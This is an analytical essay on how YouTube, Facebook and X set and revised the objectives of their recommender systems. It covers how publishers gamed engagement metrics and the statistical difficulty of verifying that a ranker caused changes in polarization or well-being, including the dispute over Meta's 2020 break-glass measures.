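When the engineer Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, his team valued views above all else. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, a ranker trained to maximize clicks sharply increased view counts, but people switched quickly between videos instead of finishing long ones. Goodrow's 2021 account for YouTube gives the example of someone who looks for Wimbledon highlights and keeps landing on videos of fans in their bedrooms talking about the match.

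In 2012 YouTube switched to rewarding watch time, first for suggested videos and then for search, with the stated aim of giving viewers more value. Views immediately fell by 20%. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube reported that total viewing time rose at once and kept rising, and took this as a sign that viewers were happier. It was therefore judging the change by the same metric it had started rewarding. YouTube also noted in the post that longer viewing creates more opportunities for revenue, so it had a reason to like the result whether or not viewers were happier. Cunningham and colleagues write that the switch raised long-run retention and cite Goodrow's account, but Goodrow mentions only the fall in views there.

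Goodrow later conceded that not all watch time is equal, since people stay up late watching videos they then regret. YouTube responded with "valued watch time", which counts only videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five. If someone watches 40 minutes of videos they rate five stars and 60 minutes of videos they rate two, only the 40 minutes count. YouTube predicts the ratings that viewers don't give, and checks its predictions against real ratings kept out of the training data. Arab News reported in 2017 that the company was surveying nearly 10% of its users and giving less emphasis to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, though its chief goal was still to maximize viewing time.

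YouTube's engineers saw a weakness in this measure. Goodrow told reporters that people say they are satisfied with all sorts of videos, including ones that call the moon landing a hoax. YouTube therefore added a separate system, in which paid raters judge whether videos are misleading or harmful and a model uses their judgments to classify videos across the site. After YouTube began demoting such "borderline" videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching them through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. That is a large drop in exposure as YouTube defines it, but it doesn't show whether fewer people came to believe in hoaxes.

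There is a clearer comparison for an earlier change, in 2015, when YouTube began demoting sensational, tabloid-style videos. Cunningham and colleagues, quoting Goodrow from a 2017 book, report that watch time had fallen 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months had recovered and exceeded that of a holdout group. In his 2021 account, Goodrow leaves out the initial loss and says that watch time rose 0.5% over two and a half months. If the fuller version is right, an ordinary two-week launch test would probably have led YouTube to reject a change that helped the business.

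It is unknown how much weight YouTube gives to viewer satisfaction today. Bergen and Shaw (2019) reported in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* that the company had two new internal metrics, total time on the site and "quality watch time", and was still deciding how to define quality. They relied on unnamed sources, and YouTube declined to comment on the metrics. Mozilla, which campaigns for changes to YouTube's recommendations, argues that the company still puts engagement ahead of well-being. YouTube says it uses surveys, but Mozilla could still be right if YouTube gives them little weight.

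### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal of Facebook's product teams from finding relevant content to helping people have "more meaningful social interactions". He hoped the change would improve users' well-being. Fortune (2018) reported that it would probably reduce time spent on Facebook. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, said the aim was for people to connect more with each other and consume less media in isolation.

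The measure, known inside the company as MSI, was a weighted count of interactions. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021), based on leaked documents, gives the points as 1 for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a "significant" comment. Multipliers then adjusted these for how close the two people were. Leaving the multipliers out, two invented posts show what the points do to a feed:

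| Interaction | Points | Holiday photo: probability | Holiday photo: score | Political insult: probability | Political insult: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 0.005 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| **Total** | | | **0.45** | | **0.86** |

The viewer is over three times as likely to like the photo as to like the insult, but the insult ranks higher because one viewer in 50 will write a substantial comment under it.

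Facebook had some evidence for its weights. According to an internal document described by KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, which supports the multipliers for closeness better than it supports a thirtyfold bonus for comments. The reasoning behind the emoji weight was even weaker. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook took any reaction, whether "angry" or "love", as a sign that a post had made a stronger emotional impression than a like would show.

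Outside data suggest that interactions increased. Nieman Lab (2019) reported that the analytics firm NewsWhip found engagement was 50% higher in the first months of 2019 than in 2018, with divisive subjects and "angry" reactions prominent. But this comparison had no control group, and engagement was only about 10% above its 2017 level. NewsWhip said only that the focus on friends and family may have contributed to the increase.

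Facebook kept a control group on the old ranker for six months and then surveyed 100,000 people. Cunningham and colleagues, citing leaked documents, report no difference in general well-being, which the change was meant to improve. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations, so a noticeable average benefit to individual users is unlikely. In a separate holdout test in 2018, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction with Facebook rose by 0.5%. Neither test could measure how publishers adapted to the new ranker.

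Facebook told publishers which interactions its ranking rewarded. *Facebook webinar re*, a set of unofficial notes from a 2018 briefing for news organizations, lists a share as a meaningful interaction with a high weight. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook executive that the most divisive material was going viral and that publishers had an incentive to make more of it. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook traffic, so Peretti had a stake in how Facebook ranked posts. Political parties made similar complaints. The Journal quotes an internal report in which one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to raise the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. The estimate is the team's own, and a party has a reason to blame an algorithm for its attacks. Still, Facebook's researchers heard the same thing from people with different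 interests. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, recalled in the interview *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024) that many publishers told the company they weren't proud of what its incentives led them to post.

Facebook corrected the formula piece by piece. The Washington Post reported that it cut the weight of the angry reaction in stages and set it to zero in 2020. In 2021 it stopped counting predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. Staff had proposed a similar change for every kind of post, but Zuckerberg rejected it. Two other platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe said that they also rank political and health content differently. The exception for politics suggests that Facebook considered comments a bad proxy there, but posts that set off arguments about family or parenting still get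 full credit for comments.

### Demoting posts rated "bad for the world"

Around 2020, Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. An internal analysis found that the posts with the widest reach, especially the top 1% or 2%, were rated "bad" more often and "good" less often than the average post. To try to reduce harmful content, the company then trained a model to predict users' answers.

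The New York Times reported in November 2020 that Facebook had tried demoting posts that a model predicted users would call bad. Users saw fewer of these posts but also opened Facebook less often, though the newspaper gave no figure for the fall in visits. Facebook then tested and adopted a weaker demotion spread over more posts, which left more objectionable content in the feed than the first version but did not reduce visits.

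The experiment moved its target measure in the intended direction, but the company based its decision on a different one. This fits the account of Cunningham (2023), an economist who used to work at Facebook. He writes that executives care most about long-run retention, usually measured by daily users, and would give up a lot of engagement for it. They would even accept a short-term loss of daily users, he writes, if someone could show with confidence that the number would later be higher. Nobody had shown that for this demotion. The loss might have reversed, as the loss from demoting tabloid videos reportedly did at YouTube, or it might have grown. Producers also hadn't had time to adapt, so the test couldn't show whether they would have cleaned up their posts.

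Cunningham and colleagues note that, according to former employees, Facebook chose the "good for the world" survey question because the answers correlated with existing measures of misinformation. They add that a company can try different wordings until it finds a harmless-sounding question that justifies a demotion it already wanted. Answers to a question chosen this way are weak independent evidence of what users want.

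### What practitioners say keeps users

The 18 participants in the workshop held by Cunningham and colleagues agreed on a series of propositions in private, and the authors then looked for public evidence of each. The support is uneven:

| Proposition | Public evidence | Testimony from the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement-based ranking keeps people on a platform more than a chronological feed | Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram in the 2020 experiments; users in Twitter's chronological holdout saw about 38% fewer posts a day | Multiple platforms saw losses that lasted months or years |
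| Rewarding quality improves long-run retention | Facebook's two-year holdout on clickbait and similar content; YouTube's tabloid demotion | Most participants believed it |
| Ranking by predicted survey answers improves retention | No clear evidence in 2024 | Multiple platforms had at least one survey model that correlated with retention |
| Posts that appeal to a varied audience tend to be better | An internal Facebook study of comments; Twitter's program of user-written notes | A common impression |

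Academics published the design and results of the 2020 experiments, so outsiders can examine them. Most of the other public evidence consists of single figures that outsiders cannot recalculate, taken from leaked slides, company posts or journalists' books. The small gain in sessions in Meta's "Retentive Relevance" test has since narrowed the gap in the third row a little.

The second row matters most for social outcomes, since it implies that companies can improve their feeds without losing users. It's also the row where selective evidence is the biggest concern. Stray told Hendrix that the authors, who included employees of LinkedIn and Pinterest, had wanted to pay special attention to cases in which doing the right thing is also good for business. "Quality" also covers very different things, from spam to misinformation. In the Facebook holdout, the terms for clickbait and for pages stuffed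 with advertisements had the biggest effect. Removing those helps almost any reader, but removing posts that a partisan enjoys may not.

Iyer concludes from that holdout that it is hard to persuade managers to accept worse figures this quarter for a benefit two years away, particularly when nobody knows in advance which changes will produce it.

Negative feedback that takes users little effort is one of the more promising signals. In 2022 Facebook used clicks on the small X in the corner of a post to train a model to predict dislike, and added that model to the ranker. According to a leaked analysis, survey ratings of posts as "worth your time" rose by 3.3% and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8% to 10%. Ratings of posts as leading to useful political discussion rose by 4.3%. These political ratings are still opinions about posts, but they concern politics more directly than a comment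 count does.

The platforms at the workshop may not be typical. Most of them used surveys about single posts, while a commentary by the Knight-Georgetown Institute found the use of surveys as ranking signals "far from pervasive". Companies that invest in such signals may also be more willing to send people to a workshop about them, which could explain the difference.

### How producers gamed each measure

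Publishers gamed each measure differently. When likes and comments counted, pages asked for them with posts such as "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" Facebook staff sorted hundreds of thousands of posts to train a model that recognizes such requests (Silverman and Huang, 2017, *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook*). Some publishers had also been uploading still images as videos because, as Snopes (2017) reported, the ranker gave videos more weight. A 2019 Facebook analysis found that people in Kosovo and Macedonia ran many of the most popular pages for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans, mostly by reposting material that had already done well.

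Facebook began demoting engagement bait, posts that explicitly ask for reactions, comments or shares, in December 2017, a month before it announced its new emphasis on interactions. The penalty seems to work, but it depends on a post's form rather than its purpose. *How to Avoid Lower Priority for Smoking Cessation Support Content on Facebook* found that posts with engagement bait reached fewer of a page's fans even when they were meant to help people stop smoking. A detector like this catches explicit requests but misses provocative posts that get comments without asking for them.

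Rewarding watch time gave creators a reason to change the length of their videos. As early as 2012, YouTube warned them against making videos longer to collect more minutes, or shorter so that a higher share of viewers would reach the end. It said neither would help, because ranking depended on the whole viewing session. Many creators concluded otherwise. In Digiday's *Creators are making longer videos to cater to the YouTube algorithm*, the comedian Cody Ko says he lengthened his videos from six or seven minutes to 12 to 16, both to suit the algorithm and to fit more advertisements. He also found that longer videos held his viewers better, so viewers may have welcomed some of the added minutes.

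Loyal fans and angry viewers can skew satisfaction ratings. Bergen and Shaw cite Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, whose recent videos had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Its audience had chosen to watch it, so their approval is little evidence of what anyone else would think. Viewers angry about YouTube's policies also disliked the company's own review of 2018 in large numbers. Random surveys are harder to manipulate this way than buttons that anyone can press. Several platforms limit how much one user's reports and blocks can count, because some people use them to make their opponents' posts less visible.

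### Paying creators for measured behaviour

A ranker rewards producers with attention, and some platforms also pay them. YouTube has shared advertising revenue with creators since 2008, according to *Characterizing Alternative Monetization Strategies on YouTube* (2022). To qualify, a channel needed 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the previous 12 months, as *Conspiracy Brokers* (2022) describes. Both thresholds measure viewers' behaviour, and the payments depend on views and advertisements. A creator who pads a video can therefore gain both attention from the ranker and money from advertisers.

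*Advertising and Content Differentiation* (Kerkhof, 2021) estimates how the chance to show more advertisements affects a YouTube channel, using about a million videos by German creators. YouTube allowed one advertising break in a video shorter than ten minutes and any number in a longer one, but many creators didn't know this until a new tool made the rule obvious in November 2015. Creators whose videos already ran close to ten minutes could most easily pass that length, so Kerkhof used this closeness to estimate the effect.

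The additional breaks made creators 20 percentage points less likely to cover mainstream subjects, a drop of about half. Her explanation is that viewers who dislike advertisements can easily find another popular make-up tutorial but not another video on a rare hobby. Videos with more breaks got more views but relatively fewer likes, perhaps because the videos got worse or only because people resented the interruptions. The payment rule didn't depend on subject matter, yet it changed what people made videos about, which nobody would have found by looking at video length alone.

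US creators uploaded 6.6 million videos of at least 20 minutes in the first quarter of 2026, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to eMarketer's *Long-form YouTube is becoming a serious TV-equivalent media buy*. More people also watch YouTube on televisions, which suit long programmes, so the increase doesn't measure how much creators pad their videos.

X began sharing advertising revenue with creators in July 2023. At first it paid them for advertisements shown to paying subscribers in the replies to their posts, so a post that started a long argument could earn more than one that readers approved of without replying. In late 2024 it switched to paying for engagement from those subscribers. Counting only subscribers' engagement makes fake accounts more expensive to use, but X still pays for angry reactions as well as approving ones.

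Withholding advertising money has a limited effect on creators. YouTube removes advertisements from videos that break its rules for advertisers, but creators respond by linking to sites such as Patreon, where fans pay them directly. As long as the ranker keeps recommending their channels, YouTube is still helping them reach people who might pay.

### Objectives in 2025 and 2026

The official goals now sound much closer to well-being than those of 2012. In 2026 YouTube's help pages list its goals as helping viewers find videos they want to watch and maximizing their long-term satisfaction. Search Engine Journal quotes a YouTube employee in 2025 as saying that the company tries to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do, though clicks and watch time remain important. X's published weights show less change. In August 2026 its ranker weighted a predicted reply ten times as heavily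 as a like, a milder version of the bonus for comments that Facebook had already withdrawn from political posts.

AI companies have started their own feeds. When OpenAI launched Sora, an app for AI-generated videos, in September 2025, it said it would periodically poll users about their well-being and offer them the option to adjust their feed. As described, a bad answer would prompt that offer, but it wouldn't lower the scores of the videos the user saw before the poll or require a team to drop a new version of the feed.

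Such a design relies on people using the setting. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of users touch any ranking control other than "follow". According to a Meta document quoted in a court case, 0.72% of people hid their like counts when they had to opt in, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Prompts help, and one platform raised participation as much as tenfold with better placement and reminders. A poll that ends in an offer may therefore reach more people than a menu, but most of them will keep watching what the default ranker picks.

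## Verifying that the recommender caused the outcome

A platform can report a real improvement in a social indicator that its recommender did not cause. Suppose three platforms change their recommenders in the year after an election, and warmth between the supporters of two parties rises by 2 degrees that year. The end of the campaign may have caused the entire rise, but each platform could claim credit for it. A foundation that paid all three for the rise would pay for 6 degrees of improvement when the country had gained only 2.

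A platform can also deserve credit when the indicator gets worse. US affective polarization has been rising by about 0.6 degrees a year. If it would have risen by that much next year but a new ranker held the rise to 0.2 degrees, the ranker prevented 0.4 degrees of the increase, even though a chart would only show polarization still going up.

A recommender's credit depends on the difference between the measured outcome and what would have happened otherwise, which a randomized experiment can estimate. But the estimate can mislead if the experiment includes too few people, if the treatment and control groups influence each other, if it ends too early, or if the company that earns the reward controls the comparison.

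### How many people a test needs

The necessary sample grows with the square of the precision required, so halving the effect to be detected quadruples the number of people. Earlier answers from the same people help. Someone who felt cold towards the other party in January will probably feel cold in July under any ranker, and researchers can subtract the part of the July answer that the January answer predicts. This adds the factor 1 − ρ² to the formula for group size given earlier:

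people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − ρ²) ÷ effect²

Here ρ is the correlation between a person's earlier and later answers. At a correlation of 0.8, the earlier answers account for 64% of the variance in the later ones, so a test that adjusts for them needs 36% as many people as one that ignores them. The table gives the group size needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level.

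| True effect (SD) | People per group, no earlier answers | People per group, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 565 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 2,260 |
| 0.027 | 21,500 | 7,750 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 56,500 |

The third row is the average fall in polarization in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. When Stray and colleagues invited entries in 2024, they planned for about 1,500 people per ranker, enough to detect an effect of 0.1 SD. They estimated that recruiting and paying these people would cost about $50,000 per ranker, or roughly $33 a person. At that rate, two groups of 7,750 would cost about $520,000, and two groups of 21,500 would cost about $1.4 million.

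These prices are probably too low, because they leave out people who stop answering. Stray and colleagues report that 16,823 people completed the experiment's first survey, 5,700 the second and 3,739 the last. If 22% of starters finish, a test that needs 15,500 final answers has to begin with about 70,000 people. Such a test also takes work besides recruitment. In a 2026 lecture on the project, Ceren Budak, one of the researchers, described the difficulty of constructing the outcome measures, the engineering work on content filters and the effort of coordinating several institutions.

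Pooling all five rankers gave a more precise estimate than any single ranker did. Even so, judging by the confidence interval, if the true effect were 0.027 SD, an equally precise repeat of the experiment would reach statistical significance only about 60% of the time. A funder who paid only for significant results would therefore pay nothing for an equally good set of rankers about 40% of the time.

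A test needs fewer people if it measures an outcome that responds more strongly to the recommender. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* reports that an internal Facebook study found no effect on well-being and suggested asking about specific experiences instead of general sentiment. Such questions make a test cheaper, but a fall in the number of people who report seeing insults doesn't necessarily mean that hostility has fallen, so the funder would again be paying for a proxy.

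Advertisers face a similar statistical problem, even though they have good sales records and a strong financial reason to solve it. Lewis and Rao (2015) analyzed 25 large advertising experiments with US retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. A 100-point interval could run from a 50% loss to a 50% profit.

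People's spending varies so much that its standard deviation is commonly ten times the mean. Suppose customers spend $10 each on average, with an SD of $100, and an advertising campaign has to raise spending by 40 cents a person to pay for itself. That is an effect of 0.004 SD, and detecting it takes about a million people in each group. Lewis and Rao conclude that an informative experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks of data. Advertisers can at least see what nearly every customer spent without asking, whereas a platform that wants to measure hostility has to persuade people to answer a survey.

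### Paying for luck

When a funder pays for an estimated effect, part of the payment rewards chance. Suppose a foundation pays $100,000 for each 0.01 SD of estimated reduction in polarization caused by a ranker, and nothing if the estimate shows no reduction. A ranker with no effect will still appear to reduce polarization in half of all tests. The table shows the average payment, assuming there are no earlier answers from participants to subtract.

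| People per group | Ranker with no effect | Ranker with a true effect of 0.027 SD |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | $146,000 | $319,000 |
| 21,500 | $38,000 | $270,000 |
| 100,000 | $18,000 | $270,000 |

With 1,500 people per group, the useless ranker earns almost half as much as the good one. A supplier would then profit more from submitting many cheap rankers than from spending years improving one.

Paying only for statistically significant reductions doesn't solve this. With 1,500 people per group, an estimate has to exceed about 0.072 SD to be significant. The good ranker therefore earns money only when chance inflates its estimated effect to more than two and a half times the true effect, which happens in about 11% of tests. A useless ranker passes 2.5% of the time. If one in ten submitted rankers works and the rest are useless, about two-thirds of those that pass will be useless. With 21,500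 people per group, that share falls to about a fifth.

The foundation could charge suppliers for unfavourable estimates, so that good and bad luck cancel out on average. But suppliers would then bear large random losses, the kind of risk that makes a weak incentive best in the contract model of Holmstrom and Milgrom. It could also discount each estimate according to its precision:

credited effect = estimate × V ÷ (V + SE²)

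V is the variance of true effects among rankers, and SE is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. If true effects are spread around zero with an SD of 0.02, an estimate of 0.10 SD counts as only 0.023 when it comes from the test with 1,500 people per group, and as 0.081 with 21,500 per group. This correction is fair if V is known. But so few experiments have measured effects on attitudes that the two sides of a contract could reasonably disagree about V, and a lot of money would depend on it.

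### When the groups influence each other

On a social network, one person's ranker also affects other people, because people see what their friends share. Statisticians call this interference, and the usual comparison assumes it doesn't happen.

Suppose re-ranking someone's own feed lowers their hostility by 1 degree, and re-ranking all of their friends' feeds lowers it by another 0.8 degrees because the friends pass on fewer attacks. In a test on a random half of users, about half of everyone's friends have the new ranker.

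| | From own feed | From friends' feeds | Total fall in hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| New-ranker group | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Old-ranker group | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Difference the test measures** | | | **1.0** |
| **Effect of giving everyone the new ranker** | 1.0 | 0.8 | **1.8** |

The test misses almost half of the benefit because some of it reaches the old-ranker group. The test can also overstate the benefit. If the new ranker hides heated threads from half the users, those looking for an argument may argue with the other half instead. Hostility in the old-ranker group then rises, which makes the new ranker look better than it is. Similarly, job advice looks more effective than it is when advised job seekers take vacancies from others.

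How creators will respond is a larger source of uncertainty. A columnist with a million followers has little reason to write differently for a test that covers 1% of them, but may write very differently once the whole platform adopts the ranker. Stray and colleagues expect platform-wide adoption to increase the benefit, but acknowledge that their design can't estimate this. Their expectation is plausible, but payments shouldn't be based on it.

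People also use several platforms. If Facebook became calmer, some users might argue on X instead, and Facebook's logs would show only the improvement. Surveying people regardless of which platforms they use would capture both changes. Dividing the credit would still be hard if two platforms changed their rankers in the same months and each change made the other more effective.

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomized trials work well for outcomes of individuals who don't affect one another, but poorly for outcomes of a whole system, such as society's polarization. This is a good objection to treating a user-level effect as the total effect, but the user-level effect still has value. In the first example above, a funder who paid for the measured 1.0 degree would be paying for a real change.

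### Randomizing whole areas

A platform can reduce interference by assigning everyone in a town, region or cluster of friends to the same ranker. Most of a person's contacts then have the same ranker as they do, and a local newspaper has a reason to adapt to the new ranker if nearly all its readers have it.

The cost is precision. People in the same area resemble one another and experience the same local events, so a thousand answers from one town are worth far fewer than a thousand answers from all over the country. Survey statisticians express the loss as a multiplier on the sample size:

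multiplier = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

In this formula, m is the number of people surveyed in each area, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation between people that comes from differences between areas. The table uses an ICC of 0.01, an effect of 0.027 SD, and no earlier survey answers.

| People surveyed per area | Multiplier | People per group | Areas per group |
|---|---|---|---|
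| 50 | 1.49 | 32,000 | 641 |
| 200 | 2.99 | 64,300 | 321 |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 236,000 | 236 |

The platform needs at least about 215 areas per group, or 430 in total, however many people it surveys in each area, but the United States has only about 210 television markets. If earlier surveys of the same people and places reduced the unexplained variation by 64% both within and between areas, the platform could run the test by splitting the 210 markets into two groups and surveying about 280 people in each market, or roughly 58,000 in all. Under the same assumptions, it would need to survey 15,500 people if it assigned users individually, so assigning whole markets to protect against interference would almost quadruple the number of people surveyed.

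The protection would also be partial, because voters in Ohio and Oregon read the same senators and national newspapers, whose audiences would fall into both groups. Testing how those senators and newspapers adapt would require changing the ranker for a whole country, and there are too few comparable countries to randomize. Grouping users by whom they interact with rather than where they live keeps more friendships inside a cluster but does little about nationally famous accounts.

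Researchers could measure interference, rather than just avoid it, by varying the share of people treated across areas, as Altmann and colleagues did with job advice in Denmark. This would require an even larger sample, because the test has to detect a small variation in an effect that is already small.

### How long to keep measuring

In Facebook's holdout on clickbait and similar content, an early gain in activity became a loss after two years. This is a good reason not to base payment on the first result alone. A contract could hold back part of the payment until a later survey, as long as that survey includes people who have left the platform.

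Waiting longer also creates a problem, because the platform keeps changing. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger argues that nobody can replicate the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram because both services have already changed dramatically. He notes that Instagram shifted to a heavily algorithmic feed in 2021, after those experiments had ended.

*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) shows how large such changes can be. It compares 5.2 million posts by 40 news organizations with about 400,000 posts by 21 other pages. Reactions to the news posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to the other pages rose. The paper attributes the fall to Facebook's ranking because neither the supply of news nor interest in it had fallen as much. Reactions to news rose again in 2025. An effect that researchers verified in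 2021 might therefore not have applied to the feed of 2023.

The old ranker is also difficult to preserve. Spammers keep inventing new tricks, and engineers have to update the filters and retrain the prediction models to keep the feed usable. If they neglect the holdout group's version, it will deteriorate, and the new ranker will appear to get better without changing. A company that earns money on the difference between the groups would profit from this neglect. It could also increase the difference deliberately without falsifying any survey answers, for example by showing the holdout group more advertisements.

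### The dispute over Meta's comparison group

Between 24 September and 23 December 2020, Guess and colleagues compared Facebook's ranker with a chronological feed and detected no effect on political attitudes. They also reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. Around the election on 3 November, Meta introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures on Facebook, some of which pushed down news from unreliable sources. These measures changed the comparison group's ranked feed partway through the experiment.

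In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) checked how much the emergency measures could have affected the experiment's results, using a separate Meta dataset of link views and independent ratings of news outlets' accuracy. The share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets dropped by about 24% in the period after the election, which overlapped with the second half of the experiment. They concluded that the measures may account for a considerable part of the advantage that Guess and colleagues had found for the ranked feed.

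A rough calculation shows how much the measures could have affected the comparison. If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set at 100, the ranked feed's share is 59. If the measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed, the ranked feed's share without them would have been about 78. If they applied only from election day, it would have been about 68. On these assumptions, the ranked feed would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed without the measures, but by 22% to 32% instead of 41%. The two datasets define untrustworthy content differently, so this range is only illustrative. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge of election falsehoods may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

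The measures didn't stay constant either. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) draws on a leaked congressional memo, which Jackson helped to write, that describes 12 of the 63 measures. Facebook demoted suspected hate speech in proportion to the estimated probability that a post broke the rules. It stopped doing this in early December and resumed after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. On 30 November, it also stopped a similar demotion of posts with keywords about voter fraud. The comparison group therefore seems to have had the ordinary ranker for about six weeks, a stricter one for about a month, and a partly relaxed one until the experiment ended. The congressional committee received a full list of the measures with dates but did not publish it.

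Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Guess and colleagues stood by their conclusions and pointed out that their paper had warned that changes to the ranker might affect how the results should be interpreted. They agreed that the results apply only to the ranker Facebook used at the time. Meta told Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, that it had been forthcoming about the measures. Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as an independent observer, told Thorp that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much.

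Thorp decided that the paper needed no correction, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. He published an editorial anyway so that people who cited the paper would know about the concerns. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* is harsher. It argues that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the measures and that this omission leaves fundamental doubts about the data.

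The critics are right that the experiment compared a chronological feed with an emergency feed, so Meta can't use its finding on attitudes as evidence that the everyday ranker is harmless. But the dispute doesn't show that the everyday ranker polarizes people. There is also no evidence that Meta adopted the emergency measures to influence the study, and the election gave it an obvious other reason. Preregistration couldn't have prevented the problem, because it bound the researchers to their plan but didn't require Meta to keep its ranker unchanged. If a contract paid for the difference between two feeds, a company with the same freedom could change its own payment by altering its ranker.

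The argument resumed after a later study from the same project. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) reduced some users' exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70% and found no measurable effects on attitudes or beliefs. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) calls the study good science in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), but objects to the conclusions that platforms may draw from it. The comparison feed again included the emergency measures, and the treatment removed only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day.

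Rizoiu also objects that Meta's systems supplied the measure of trustworthiness as well. A source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it twice, so the study treated misleading sources that they missed as trustworthy. He cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of those that fact-checkers caught. Twelve of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees, though the lead academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text. Wagner had earlier described such arrangements as "independence by permission".

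### Holdouts and surveys that outsiders can check

Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by a group of researchers and technologists, proposes legally requiring platforms to run long holdouts continuously, for at least 12 months each, and to publish the aggregate results. An independent third party would audit the experiments. Platforms would also measure and disclose the harm their recommenders do to groups at particular risk.

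Such a rule would supply a counterfactual and a long enough period, and publishing every result would prevent companies from reporting only the flattering ones. An auditor could check the random assignment and the list of changes to both feeds, a list that was missing in 2020. But the results would still omit the effects of creators adapting to the new ranker. A holdout that excludes people from every change made in a year also measures only the combined effect of those changes. If polarization falls, the company may deserve credit, but the result wouldn't show how much was due to the team that added one term to the ranking score.

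The requirement also wouldn't ensure that companies measure social outcomes, since a company could comply by reporting a year of clicks and time spent. To reward a social outcome, the law or contract would have to name in advance the outcome and the survey used to measure it.

*Long-Term User Value* (2025), a related guide from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, recommends outside surveys of whether users regret their time on a platform or feel they have lost control of it. Pollsters can ask these questions without the company's permission, and a high rate of regret would contradict a claim that the ranker serves people's long-term interests. But pollsters can't tell which ranker a respondent had. If regret falls from 40% to 35% after a redesign, the redesign may have helped, or the most regretful users may have quit.

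An outside survey is much more informative when it covers both groups of a holdout. The platform could assign users at random and give a polling organization contact details for a sample of consenting users from each group, without saying which group is which. The pollster would collect the answers and deposit them with an auditor before learning the assignments. The platform could still influence the feeds, but it could not choose the questions, drop unfavorable answers or stop the survey when the results looked good.

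### Experiments without the platform

Browser extensions let researchers assign feeds without the platform's help. Piccardi and colleagues built theirs because platforms avoid experiments that might bring lawsuits or reduce revenue, which leaves many possible rankers untested. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, likewise observes that field experiments on platform features usually need the platform's collaboration and rarely get it.

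With an extension, the researchers control the assignment, the survey and the added ranker. The platform can still change its own ranker during the experiment, but the change reaches both groups. An emergency measure like Meta's could make the added ranker more or less effective without directly favouring either group.

However, an extension can't put someone back on last year's version of Facebook's ranker, because only Facebook has it. Outsiders can randomly assign people to settings that a platform offers to everyone, as Gauthier and colleagues did with X's two feeds. But a company that claims its latest update reduced hostility won't usually offer the previous version as a setting, so an outside auditor needs the company's cooperation, or a law that compels it, to test the claim.

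### Audits and data access in Europe

Bagchi and colleagues hoped that the EU's Digital Services Act, if properly enforced, would let researchers audit platforms independently. The Act gives outsiders two ways to do this.

The first is a yearly audit, which the largest platforms must commission and pay for, though the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The first reports appeared in late 2024. Auditors examine whether a platform has met its legal duties, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. A platform can meet that duty by documenting a reasonable process, so a favourable audit doesn't establish that the ranker changed anyone's hostility or well-being.

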